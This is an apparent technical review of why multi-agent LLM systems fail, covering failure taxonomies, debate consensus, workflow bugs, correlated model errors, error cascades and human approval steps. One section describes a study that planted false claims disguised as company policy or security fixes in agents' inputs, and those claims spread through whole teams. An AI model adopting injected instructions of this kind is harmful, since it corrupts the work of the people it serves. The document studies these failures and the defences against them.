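The models in MAST's dataset date from 2023 to early 2025. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* applied MAST's labels to 310 runs in which agents using three later models investigated computer system outages by reading logs and measurements. According to Cemri, Pan and Stoica, runs with Gemini 3 Flash contained 2.6 failure modes on average, usually related to a single obstacle, while runs with GPT-OSS-120B contained 5.3 because one small mistake led to others.

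Incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones most clearly. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports it in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones for Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap is expected, because an agent that settles on a wrong diagnosis has almost by definition verified it incorrectly. The rates for successful runs are more informative. Half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs included incorrect verification, so a correct result is weak evidence that the agent verified its work correctly.

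None of the three models is among the strongest as of December 2026, and the tasks involved long sequences of tool calls more than conversations between agents. The study suggests that a stronger model makes fewer kinds of mistakes in a run, but it doesn't show how often a team built on a current flagship model would fail.

### Agreeing too early

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 7,300 tasks in which several agents answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own over several rounds. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, programming and general knowledge. The agents gave a wrong final answer in 3,543 tasks, 3,211 of which had lasted more than one round.

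Pitre and colleagues used these failed debates to build a taxonomy of six categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery from errors, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. Models did most of the labeling. On a sample of 200 debates, the labels matched those of human annotators fairly well, scoring 0.91 out of 1 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the detailed ones. The researchers then labeled 500 debates that had ended with the right answer and compared them with the failed ones.

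| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery from errors | 37% | 94% |
| Premature consensus, a type of consensus error | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing, a type of recovery error | 8% | 60% |

The agents made reasoning errors and misused evidence equally often in successful and failed debates. Debates failed when nobody corrected the mistakes. This result, shown in the last rows of the table, is partly true by definition, because a group that ends with a wrong answer has necessarily failed to recover. But the equal error rates in the top rows do not follow from the definitions, and they suggest that catching mistakes in time matters more than preventing every one.

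The second round often decided the outcome. Once the agents had read one another's answers, they made fewer individual reasoning errors but more consensus errors. Agents who started with the right answer but were in the minority changed the group's answer in 5.8% of debates and failed to do so in 13.5%. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case where agents estimating a probability criticized one another's views until a correct minority view disappeared.

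Pitre and colleagues emphasize such losses, but in their data discussion helped more often than it hurt. It turned a wrong initial majority into a right answer in 20.7% of debates and a right one into a wrong answer in 3.6%. Much of the gain came from medical questions, where 56.2% of debates went from a wrong majority to a right answer. On ethical questions, however, discussion corrected the answer in 3.3% of debates and made it wrong in 12.3%.

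Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting the agents look up documents reduced them from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining several facts. For the invoice team, this suggests giving the reviewer the original invoice before adding a second reviewer. The evidence is limited because the agents ran on open-weight models, some very small, and debated questions with known answers. Pitre and colleagues did not study teams that work for hours with files and tools.

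### What users report

Developers' bug reports often describe problems that MAST doesn't cover. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 1,196 failures of agent systems from public reports and code changes on GitHub up to August 2025. They matched their own categories to MAST's and found that 63% of the failures were of a type MAST doesn't include. They also read 50 of the failures individually and judged that 39 did not fit MAST.

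Most of these reports concern task execution, including tools, outside services and infrastructure, while the academic literature concentrates on planning and reasoning. The counts don't show that tools fail more often than plans, because a failed tool call usually produces an error message that a developer can report, whereas a poor plan may just lead to a mediocre result. For this reason, Li and colleagues warn against reading the counts as true frequencies.

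Their categories do help separate an agent's faults from those of its surroundings. Suppose the bookkeeper's call to the bank fails five times in a row. If the bank's error message explained how to correct the request and the bookkeeper ignored it, the bookkeeper was at fault. If the request was valid but the bank had changed its interface, a better model would not have helped.

### Six kinds of workflow bug

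A team can also fail because its steps are connected incorrectly, even if every agent and outside service works. In November 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues studied such failures in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*. They collected 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework, CrewAI and Langflow. They classed 783 as workflow bugs, meaning defects in how a workflow's steps are connected, and excluded problems caused by settings, the environment or the quality of the model.

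The 91% figure is weak evidence of how common workflow bugs are. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 861 reports from the many more in those trackers, and they probably looked for likely candidates. The collection is useful for the kinds of mistakes it contains, which they grouped into six categories derived from 31 of the most discussed reports.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
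|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | A step can never start, or a loop can never end | A developer defines a step but connects nothing to it |
| Broken data handoffs | A step sends data that the next one can't accept | A safety check sends its verdict in a form that no later step reads |
| Misrouted dispatch | A route leads nowhere or to the wrong place | A step passes control to a name that doesn't exist |
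| Corrupted shared state | Steps overwrite or misread shared data | Two parallel steps write to the same field |
| Unwired subflows | A workflow inside another one lacks an input | The outer workflow never answers the inner one's request |
| Role and interrupt violations | A step exceeds its role, or a pause for approval comes at the wrong point | A manager that should only choose the next speaker also has tools |

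Routes to missing steps often come from typos. In one LangGraph report, a developer had registered a step as `researcher_tools`, but the code sent control to `researcher_tool_node`. LangGraph accepted the program because the destination is ordinary text, and the error appeared only when a run reached that point.

A lost concurrent write is harder to notice. Suppose the company runs two bookkeepers that record payments in a shared field called `paid`. One writes "invoice 2207" and the other "invoice 2208" at the same moment. If the field keeps only the last value, one entry disappears, and the team may later pay that invoice again. Frameworks such as LangGraph let the developer attach a reducer, a rule for combining simultaneous writes, for example by adding both entries to a list. Without a reducer, LangGraph may lose a write or stop with an error, according to Chen and colleagues.

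About a quarter of the 783 bugs are visible in the shape of the graph, like the route to a missing step. The rest depend on how the steps behave. A diagram of the two bookkeepers would show two arrows pointing to `paid`, but not what happens when both write at once. In Microsoft Agent Framework, 16% of the bugs were visible in the graph, compared with 49% in Haystack, which connects components into pipelines.

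### The loop that reportedly cost $47,000

Chen and colleagues use a loop between two agents as their main example. Their version has three steps. A research agent passes its findings to an agent that analyzes them, which passes the analysis to an agent that verifies it. The verifier then always sends the work back to the analyst:

research → analyze → verify → analyze → verify → …

Each connection makes sense by itself, since a verifier should be able to return work that needs correcting. But the developer forgot to add a route from the verifier to the end of the workflow, so the analyst gets another turn even if the verifier finds nothing wrong. The code is valid, so LangGraph builds it without an error, and only an outside limit on steps, time or money would stop the loop.

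Such a loop also becomes more expensive as it runs, because each call usually sends the model the whole conversation so far. If every turn adds *t* tokens, then *n* calls process

t + 2t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. With 500 tokens per turn and a price of $3 per million tokens, 100 calls cost about $8 and 400 calls about $120. Four times as many calls cost sixteen times as much.

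The $47,000 figure comes from GetOnStack, a company that was building a platform for running teams of agents. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarizes the company's account. Four LangChain agents researched market data. Two of them began asking each other for help and clarification, and continued for 11 days before anyone noticed. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*, a marketing newsletter, says GetOnStack's staff assumed the rising cost came from user growth.

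Chen and colleagues cited a later retelling rather than that account. According to Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, the story first appeared on the blogging site Medium, and the news site Tech Startups picked it up in November 2025. The Medium post mentioned four agents without giving their roles, and Tech Startups added the roles of researcher, analyst, verifier and summarizer. Anhaia's article does not contain the three-step program that Chen and colleagues present as the source of the incident, so the program is best treated as their reconstruction.

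The figures have problems too. The weekly costs are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658. None of the accounts explains the remaining $21,342 of the reported total. An 11-day loop also doesn't easily explain why costs were already rising sharply in the second of four weeks. Chen and colleagues add that a properly limited run should have cost less than $50, but in Anhaia's article $50 is only a suggested spending limit.

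ZenML notes that the story also serves as an advertisement for GetOnStack's product, which includes spending limits and loop detection. Neither ZenML nor Anhaia reproduces an invoice, a trace or the system's code. The incident may well have happened, since the mechanism is simple and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalog of 63 incidents that includes runaway loops and exhausted budgets. But the only evidence for the cost is GetOnStack's own account.

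Anhaia recommends a limit on steps, a spending limit for each conversation, and a check for repeated tool calls. The check computes a short code from each call and stops the run when the same code appears twice. It would miss many real loops, because a slightly reworded call produces a different code. It can also stop a legitimate retry. The limits on steps and spending don't depend on wording, so they offer better protection.

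### Finding bugs before a run

A limit stops a runaway loop after the company has paid for part of it. Chen and colleagues built a static analyzer called APSIS, which looks for bugs in a workflow before anyone runs it.

APSIS first translates the workflow into a graph that has the same form for every framework. The graph contains the steps, the connections between them and the shared fields. APSIS also adds labels for behavior, such as whether a step can start without a certain input, what role an agent has, and how a field combines simultaneous writes. It then compares the graph with twelve patterns, each written as a logical rule. Simplified versions of three of them read as follows, where ⇐ means "if", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not":

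missing route (v, t) ⇐ step v names t as its next step ∧ ¬(a step called t exists)

lost write (c) ⇐ steps u and v both write to field c ∧ ¬(a path leads from u to v) ∧ ¬(a path leads from v to u) ∧ c keeps only the last value

endless loop (C) ⇐ every step in the group C can reach every other ∧ ¬(C has a valid exit)

In the three-step example, the analyst and the verifier can reach each other, so they form a group. The researcher isn't in the group because neither of them can reach it. No connection leads out of the group, so the third rule applies and APSIS reports the missing exit.

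Such a tool can raise false alarms. Its rule for lost writes, for example, treats two steps as simultaneous if neither leads to the other. The two bookkeepers meet this condition, but so do two alternative branches of which only one ever runs.

To test APSIS, Chen and colleagues took 135 bugs from six frameworks and paired each faulty workflow with its corrected version. APSIS found 113 of the bugs (84% recall) and wrongly flagged 11 of the corrected workflows, for a precision of 91%. It checked a typical workflow in less than a second.

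| Method | Bugs found | Corrected workflows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own checks | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, a general code analyzer | 7% | 3% |
| CodeQL, extended to read workflow graphs | 17% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 88% | 67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

The zero for the frameworks' own checks understates how many bugs they catch, because developers rarely report a bug that the framework has already flagged. The reports therefore consist mostly of bugs that those checks miss.

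The three language models read the code of each workflow and found about as many bugs as APSIS, but they also flagged about half or more of the correct workflows. When Chen and colleagues also required the models to name the right category of bug, they found only 39% to 44%. Newer models might do better. These models also judged from the code alone, whereas a developer could let a coding agent run and test the workflow.

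The labels for behavior made a large difference. APSIS found half of the bugs with only the patterns for the shape of the graph, and the labels added another 46. Half is more than expected if only a quarter of workflow bugs are visible in the graph, so the test set may contain a larger share of visible bugs than the full collection. If so, APSIS would find a smaller share of bugs elsewhere.

### Bugs in published projects

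Chen and colleagues also ran APSIS on more than 40 open-source projects and found 36 previously unknown bugs. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. One of the 36 was in an example that NVIDIA supplies with its agent toolkit. The example splits a batch of documents among parallel steps, which all write their summaries to the same list without a reducer. It works on small batches and fails on larger ones, so a developer who copied it might not notice the bug until the code was in use.

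Another bug was in LangChain's standard agent. After each turn of the model, a routing function decides what runs next. In some cases it returned control to the model, which was not on the list of permitted destinations, so the program crashed. This happened, for example, when an add-on supplied stored tool results and no tool had to run. A typing error in a developer's own workflow can cause the same kind of bug, but this one was in the library, so LangChain's maintainers had to fix it.

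Several of the other bugs would matter for safety even without an attacker. In one project, all customers shared a single memory store, which could expose one customer's data to another. In another, the final version of a text reached the user without going through the reviewer. In a third, an approval could resume the wrong run.

### What APSIS cannot see

The recall of 84% applies only to bugs that show up in the workflow's code. Chen and colleagues excluded all others from the test, along with bugs that they could not reproduce or that had no accepted fix. The precision also depends on the test, in which half of the workflows were faulty. If only 100 of 1,000 workflows contained a bug, the same tool would find about 84 of them and raise about 73 false alarms, so nearly half of its warnings would be wrong. The results from the open-source projects don't show how precise the tool was there,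 because Chen and colleagues list the bugs that maintainers accepted but not the total number of alarms.

APSIS also can't evaluate what the agents write. It could confirm that the reviewer runs before the payment, but not that the reviewer reads the invoice carefully. It would miss most of the failures in MAST, such as agents ignoring the task or acting against their own reasoning. It would also miss the premature agreement that Pitre and colleagues observed, because a correctly structured debate can still end with the wrong answer.

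When a model decides the next step during the run, APSIS accounts for every destination the code allows. If it can't determine the destinations, it treats the connection as unsafe. This works well for LangGraph workflows with declared routes, but it is less useful for peer-to-peer teams in which any agent can write to any other, because nearly every message could be part of a loop.

The $47,000 incident may have been of this kind. In Anhaia's description, the agents had no fixed sequence and asked each other for clarification through a tool. Either agent could have ended the loop by answering instead of asking again, but neither did. In the open-source project CopilotKit, APSIS did flag a loop whose only exit depended on a value set by a model. But no analysis of the code can predict whether a model will end the loop, so a team like this also needs a limit on steps or spending while it runs.

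## How does one agent's error spread to the others?

Suppose that handling an invoice takes five steps: an agent reads the mail, extracts the figures, matches the supplier, writes the ledger entry and makes the payment. If each step goes wrong 5% of the time and a single error spoils the result, the share of faulty runs is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

An error rate that looks tolerable for one step leaves more than one invoice in five wrong. Now add a checker that catches and corrects 80% of the errors at each step. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the share of faulty runs to

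1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

This is the usual argument for adding reviewers to a team. It assumes that the checker is no worse at catching the errors the agents actually make than at catching any others. If both run on the same model, whatever made the agent misread a figure may make the checker misread it too. Suppose that half of the errors are of this kind and the checker catches none of them, but still catches 80% of the rest. Then 3% get through at each step:

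1 − 0.97⁵ = 14.1%

The checker has lost about half its benefit. Among the five steps themselves, however, shared mistakes reduce the number of faulty runs. If all five steps fail on the same 5% of invoices, perhaps because those are badly scanned, 5% of runs are faulty instead of 22.6%. To work out how often the team fails, the company therefore has to know each step's error rate, whether the steps fail on the same invoices, and whether the checker fails on them too.

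### Different models, similar mistakes

Running the checker on a different company's model helps less than one might expect, because the two models can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Better models would make fewer errors in the invoice team, but a checker that runs on another good model might be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

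How much is a panel of such models worth? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts the panel into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. With nine judges and a measured φ of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise it above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

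These numbers may be too pessimistic for invoices. Judges were scored against the majority of 100 human annotators, and people disagreed on many of the items, so some of the shared errors were probably defensible readings. But questions with definite answers show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

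Asking the same model several times helps even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models estimated quantities, repeated answers from one model scattered around a wrong value, so averaging them removed the scatter but not the error. Different models also tended to miss in the same direction.

If all the models in a pool are wrong on the same share β of questions, voting, or any other method that picks one of the models' answers, can be right at most 1 − β of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, a β of 5.2%. The estimate based on correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%, so testing models two at a time can understate how often a whole team fails together. The limit doesn't apply to an agent that obtains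 new information, for example by running a calculation or opening the original invoice.

### When a team beats a single agent

The broadest comparison of topologies is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025). A later version covers 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six benchmarks and five architectures. One architecture is a single agent. In an independent team, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralized team has an orchestrator that also checks the results. In a decentralized team, agents debate as peers, and a hybrid team combines central orchestration with peer debate.

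All architectures had the same prompts, tools and compute budget. The table shows how much the average share of solved tasks changed relative to a single agent.

| Benchmark | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | +1.7% | −19.2% |
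| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The result depended mostly on whether the work could be divided. A question about a company can be split into news, official filings and operations, and centralized teams solved 63.1% of the financial tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent built a wall by looking up the recipe, laying out the blocks and crafting. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft. Averaged over all benchmarks and team types, teams performed 0.3% worse than a single agent. The most reliable pattern was that teams brought little or no gain once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

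Centralized teams beat independent ones on five of the six benchmarks, which is some evidence that checking helps. The exception was the command-line benchmark, which had only 20 tasks per configuration.

Centralized teams and single agents solved almost the same share of tasks overall, but the paper reports about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens for the centralized teams. The figures can't both be right if both groups used the same number of tokens, so the claim of equal compute probably refers to the limits the researchers set, not to actual use.

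### What "17 times" measures

The most striking figures in the paper are that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. It is easy to read this as 17 times as many wrong results, but the revised version distinguishes two measures. The task-level measure compares how often teams and single agents fail:

task-level amplification = team's error rate / single agent's error rate

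The error rate is the share of tasks not solved. Kim and colleagues put the task-level ratio of error rates at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are for trace-level amplification, which estimates from the tokens in the traces how much extra work coordination failures cause. The task-level ratios in the table come from the average success rates and are slightly lower than the paper's range.

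| Architecture | Tasks solved | Task-level ratio | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. Single agents failed on 53.4% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often.

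There is also a general limit, which applies even when single agents rarely fail. Suppose that each of n agents errs independently with probability p and that one error spoils the result. The team then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np. Dividing by p gives

amplification = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p ≤ n

For the five invoice steps, the ratio is 22.6% / 5% = 4.5, just under the limit of 5. Correlated errors don't raise the limit, because np already assumes that no two agents' errors coincide. The teams in the 260 configurations had at most four agents, so by this measure, their errors could not have multiplied 17 times.

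Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives this limit and extends it to a team whose central checker catches a share d of the errors, which changes the limit to n(1 − d). With five steps and a checker that catches 80% of errors, the limit is 1, so the checked team fails about as often as a single unchecked step. But Banu also treats 17.2 as a ratio of error rates, a definition the revised paper uses only at the task level. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) repeats the figures as error amplification and credits them to Cemri and colleagues, who wrote the MAST taxonomy of failures.

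Even as a measure of extra work, the trace-level figure is hard to interpret. It is highest for independent teams, although the researchers recorded no coordination failures in them because their agents never coordinate. The researchers also used one value per architecture for all six benchmarks, and the figure did not significantly predict success by itself. The paper's comparison of factual errors is more useful. Teams in which agents or an orchestrator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, while independent teams made 4.6% more. That reduction is worthwhile, but far smaller than the drop in the trace-level figure from 17.2 to 4.4 suggests.

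### One planted error in six frameworks

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) traced how a single false statement spread through six frameworks. The agents formed a chain in LangChain and MetaGPT and were connected to a central agent in LangGraph and CrewAI. In AutoGen and CAMEL, every agent received messages from every other. The researchers planted the false statement, an outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents relied on it.

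In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up adopting the error, even in some teams that had a reviewer. The researchers call this cascade amplification. In a chain, the error spread one agent at a time. In teams with a central agent, it spread to all the workers as soon as the central agent accepted it. Where all agents saw one another's messages, it reached nearly all of them within three messages.

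Their mathematical model explains why repetition matters. Let β be the chance that an agent accepts the error after one colleague repeats it. If m colleagues repeat it, the chance becomes

1 − (1 − β)ᵐ

In teams where every agent hears every other agent, the fitted β was 0.37, meaning that one colleague persuades an agent 37% of the time. Three colleagues persuade it 75% of the time, even if all three are repeating the same source. The chance that an agent drops the error in a given round, δ, was between 0% and 2.5%, so agents that had accepted the error almost never gave it up.

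Xie and colleagues derive a warning sign from this model: an error should grow early on if β × ρ is greater than δ. Here ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly the connections feed influence back into the team. It is n − 1 when all n agents receive one another's messages, but zero in a chain that runs only one way. An error can still travel down such a chain, so a low ρ doesn't prove that a system is safe. The paper describes the test as a heuristic.

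How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started, which the researchers call topological fragility. An error planted in the central agent reached 100% of the agents in both LangGraph and CrewAI, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. A central agent can thus contain a worker's error, at least when it doesn't need the worker's claim. The invoice team's orchestrator can ignore a stray remark about a data source, but it has to rely on the mail reader's extract for the amount because it has no other source.

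The error reached every agent, but this probably overstates how easily an ordinary mistake would spread, because the error was in the agents' instructions, which models are trained to follow. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, and in most settings it almost never reached the final result. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI. A transposed digit has no official wording to support it, but it doesn't look suspicious either, so it may spread at a rate somewhere in between.

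The harm also depends on how many agents receive the error directly. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six workflows on questions that required combining several documents. A factual error in the input that all agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. The largest of the three models was the most accurate without errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong. In the invoice team, the mail reader's extract is a shared input, so checking it would do more good than checking any single later step.

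### How agreement hardens an error

Suppose the mail reader reports a 1,480-euro invoice as 1,840 euros. The bookkeeper enters that figure, and the reviewer, which sees only the mail reader's extract, approves it. The orchestrator now has three reports of 1,840. Their agreement would be a good reason to trust the figure if each agent had checked the invoice independently, but only the mail reader read it, so the agreement adds no evidence about the amount.

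The error also becomes harder to remove. If a clerk later points out that the invoice shows 1,480, that correction conflicts with the extract, the ledger and a recorded approval. A model that weighs the messages in its conversation may well treat the clerk's figure as the mistake. Pitre and colleagues saw something similar in debates, where agents that began with the right answer often switched to the majority's wrong answer.

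Xie and colleagues call this growing resistance consensus inertia, but their measurement supports only part of the idea. When they corrected the error after two messages, 1.0 rounds of faulty text had built up, compared with 2.9 after four messages and 3.9 after six. A later correction almost inevitably has more faulty text before it. The count shows how much a team would have to redo, but it is weak evidence of whether the agents would accept the correction. The near-zero values of δ are better evidence of that.

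### Tracking where each claim came from

To break this pattern, a system has to count sources instead of messages. The same researchers built a layer that intercepts each message between agents and splits it into individual claims. It records every claim in a graph, along with its source and whether anything has confirmed it. A claim that follows from confirmed ones passes. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the layer returns the message to its sender for rewriting, with the conflicting evidence attached. It treats the remaining claims as uncertain and, depending on the setting, either passes them on with a warning label or uses a model to check them against a knowledge base.

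The researchers tested three settings on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, and compared them with agents that only reviewed their own messages.

| Defense | Runs without the error in the final result | Tokens per usable, correct result | Time per usable, correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review themselves | 32% | 12,700 | 92 seconds |
| Tracking, uncertain claims only labeled | 89% | 21,200 | 150 seconds |
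| Tracking, uncertain claims of central agents checked | 93% | 30,800 | 180 seconds |
| Tracking, all uncertain claims checked | 94% | 57,600 | 218 seconds |

The paper's headline claim that the layer prevents final infection in at least 89% of runs is based on the average for the cheapest setting. That average includes the bare false claims, which rarely spread anyway. The cheapest setting protected LangGraph in only 58.3% of runs when the error was disguised as company policy. Even the strictest setting protected it in only 76.7% of runs when the error was disguised as a security fix.

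Two other defenses in the test, a filter for whole messages and a ControlValve-inspired guard on the order of steps, kept the error out of the final result in 79% and 76% of runs, respectively. But they usually did so by stopping the work, and only 11% and 16% of runs produced a usable result without the error. The tracking layer barely helped when it flagged false claims without blocking them. In that setup, 3.1% of runs ended without the error, compared with 2.2% with no defense.

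The layer also needs a reliable source to check claims against, and the researchers built their own knowledge base for their tests. The invoice company can use its supplier records and purchase orders. For a one-off bill with no purchase order, the layer could only mark the amount as unconfirmed.

### The price of a central checker

A central checker sees every agent's work, so it can notice a conflict that no single agent would. For the same reason, its own errors reach everyone. This applies even to a simple rule that combines the agents' answers, as Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *More Agents, More Reliable?*. If the rule itself fails with probability v, and the agents together fail with probability f, the system fails with probability

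v + (1 − v) × f

However reliable the agents become, the result cannot fall below v.

The researchers applied this to a LangGraph pipeline that reads official hazard statements for chemicals from saved web pages. Three models read each page, and a majority vote decided which statements to keep. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 87, and a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, made 30 in 90. The vote failed once in 90 runs. Voting protected the system from the weakest model's errors but did no better than GPT-5-mini alone. By the researchers' calculation, a vote that failed on 5% of tasks would also lose most of its advantage over Gemini. The test covered only nine substances, each tested about ten times per model, so it can't show whether the vote or GPT-5-mini is more reliable.

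The formula also quantifies the trade-off for invoices. Suppose the central checker catches 80% of the errors at each step but introduces a new error in 5% of runs. The share of faulty runs is then 9.7%, which is twice the 4.9% for a checker that adds no errors but less than half of the 22.6% without a checker. The checker would have to introduce errors in about 19% of runs before the team was better off without it. If it also shares half of the agents' mistakes, 18.4% of runs are faulty, and the company is paying for a check on every step to reduce the share of faulty runs by about four percentage points.

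When a check does find an error, the agent with the most visible fault is often not the one that caused it. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function in a workflow, then tried to identify that agent. Picking the agent whose behavior had changed most was correct in 43% of cases. Subtracting the changes each agent had inherited from earlier agents raised this to 77%. In the invoice team, a wrong ledger entry would seem to be the bookkeeper's error, but rewriting the bookkeeper's prompt would not help if the mail reader had supplied the wrong figure.

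A central checker is therefore most useful when it relies on different evidence than the agents it checks do. This is another reason to have ordinary code compare payments with the company's records, since the code doesn't repeat a model's misreadings and its result doesn't depend on how many agents have approved a payment.

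## Can a person or another agent stop a bad action in time?

A check prevents harm only if it comes before the action and can stop it. A reviewer that notices a wrong bank account after the money has left can only report the loss. Frameworks therefore let developers add an approval step, where a person accepts or rejects a payment before it is made. In tests by Lazer and colleagues, such a step stopped commands that an agent had already accepted from an attacker. A company can also use other agents as reviewers, which is cheaper and allows checks at night.

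### How an approval works

Suppose the bookkeeper runs on LangChain and proposes to pay invoice 2207. The model's reply contains a call to the payment tool, but the bank has received nothing yet. According to LangChain's documentation, its human-in-the-loop middleware checks the call against the developer's list of tools that need approval. A tool that isn't on the list runs immediately. If the payment tool is on the list, the middleware halts the run, LangGraph saves a checkpoint, and the program that started the run receives an approval request to show to a person. The developer chooses which of four answers that person may give.

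| Decision | What happens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The tool runs as the model proposed | The person overlooked something |
| Edit | The tool runs with the person's values | After a large change, the model may run the tool again |
| Reject | The tool doesn't run, and the model receives feedback | The model may propose the same call again |
| Respond | The tool doesn't run, and the model receives the person's text as the tool's result | The model may take a refusal for a success |

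The last option is for a person to answer an agent's question, such as which of two suppliers is meant. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action. After the person answers, LangGraph loads the checkpoint and continues the run.

In Microsoft Agent Framework, the developer marks individual functions as needing approval. When a model calls one, the agent returns a request instead of a result, and the calling program must check for such requests and get a person to approve or reject them. According to Microsoft's documentation from before version 1.0, a workflow with several agents pauses if no other path is available. An agent on a parallel branch could therefore keep working while a person considers a request, such as one to make a payment, so each dangerous tool needs its own approval.

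### What the person sees, and for how long

A LangChain request contains the tool's name and the values the model chose, such as 1,480 euros and an account number, but not the invoice. Like the reviewer agent, a clerk who checks the request against the ledger is comparing two figures that both come from the mail reader. LangChain lets the developer supply a function that writes the request's description, and the company could use it to add the original invoice and the supplier's account on file.

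The approval request can also contain less information. CopilotKit, which connects Microsoft's framework to an application's screen, describes a short message such as "Approve running delete_file?" and a yes-or-no answer. A person can't sensibly answer "Approve running pay_invoice?" without knowing the amount and the account. The Python version adds the tool's name and inputs to the request. When a request doesn't include the inputs, the interface has to find them through the call's ID.

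According to LangChain's documentation, LangGraph waits indefinitely for an answer, so a missing answer never counts as approval, but an invoice can sit unpaid until someone remembers it. AG-UI, a protocol for exchanging approval requests between agents and user interfaces, allows an expiry time, and under its rules a late answer produces an error. Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop with AG-UI* shows how to send requests from the company's framework through AG-UI.

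The facts behind a request can change during a long wait for approval. If another clerk paid invoice 2207 by hand on Tuesday, approving the request on Wednesday causes a second payment. LangChain advises developers to recheck prices, stock or policies after a long pause, before the tool acts.

### Are nested agents covered?

Approvals can cover nested agents if they are configured carefully. In Deep Agents, LangChain's library for agents that delegate work to subagents, a subagent's approval request reaches the program that runs the main agent. According to LangChain, each subagent can have its own approval settings, which override the main agent's. If the company requires approval for payments in the orchestrator's settings but switches it off in the bookkeeper's, the bookkeeper makes payments without approval.

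Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's announcements, lists a November 13 fix that isolates the approval state of an agent used as another agent's tool. The fix implies that the two agents' approval states were not fully separate before. The same release fixed a conversion that could lose a function's approval policy when a developer used the function in a workflow written as a configuration file. Both faults were in the framework's code, so approvals could have gone wrong even if a developer had set them up correctly.

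### When the software loses the answer

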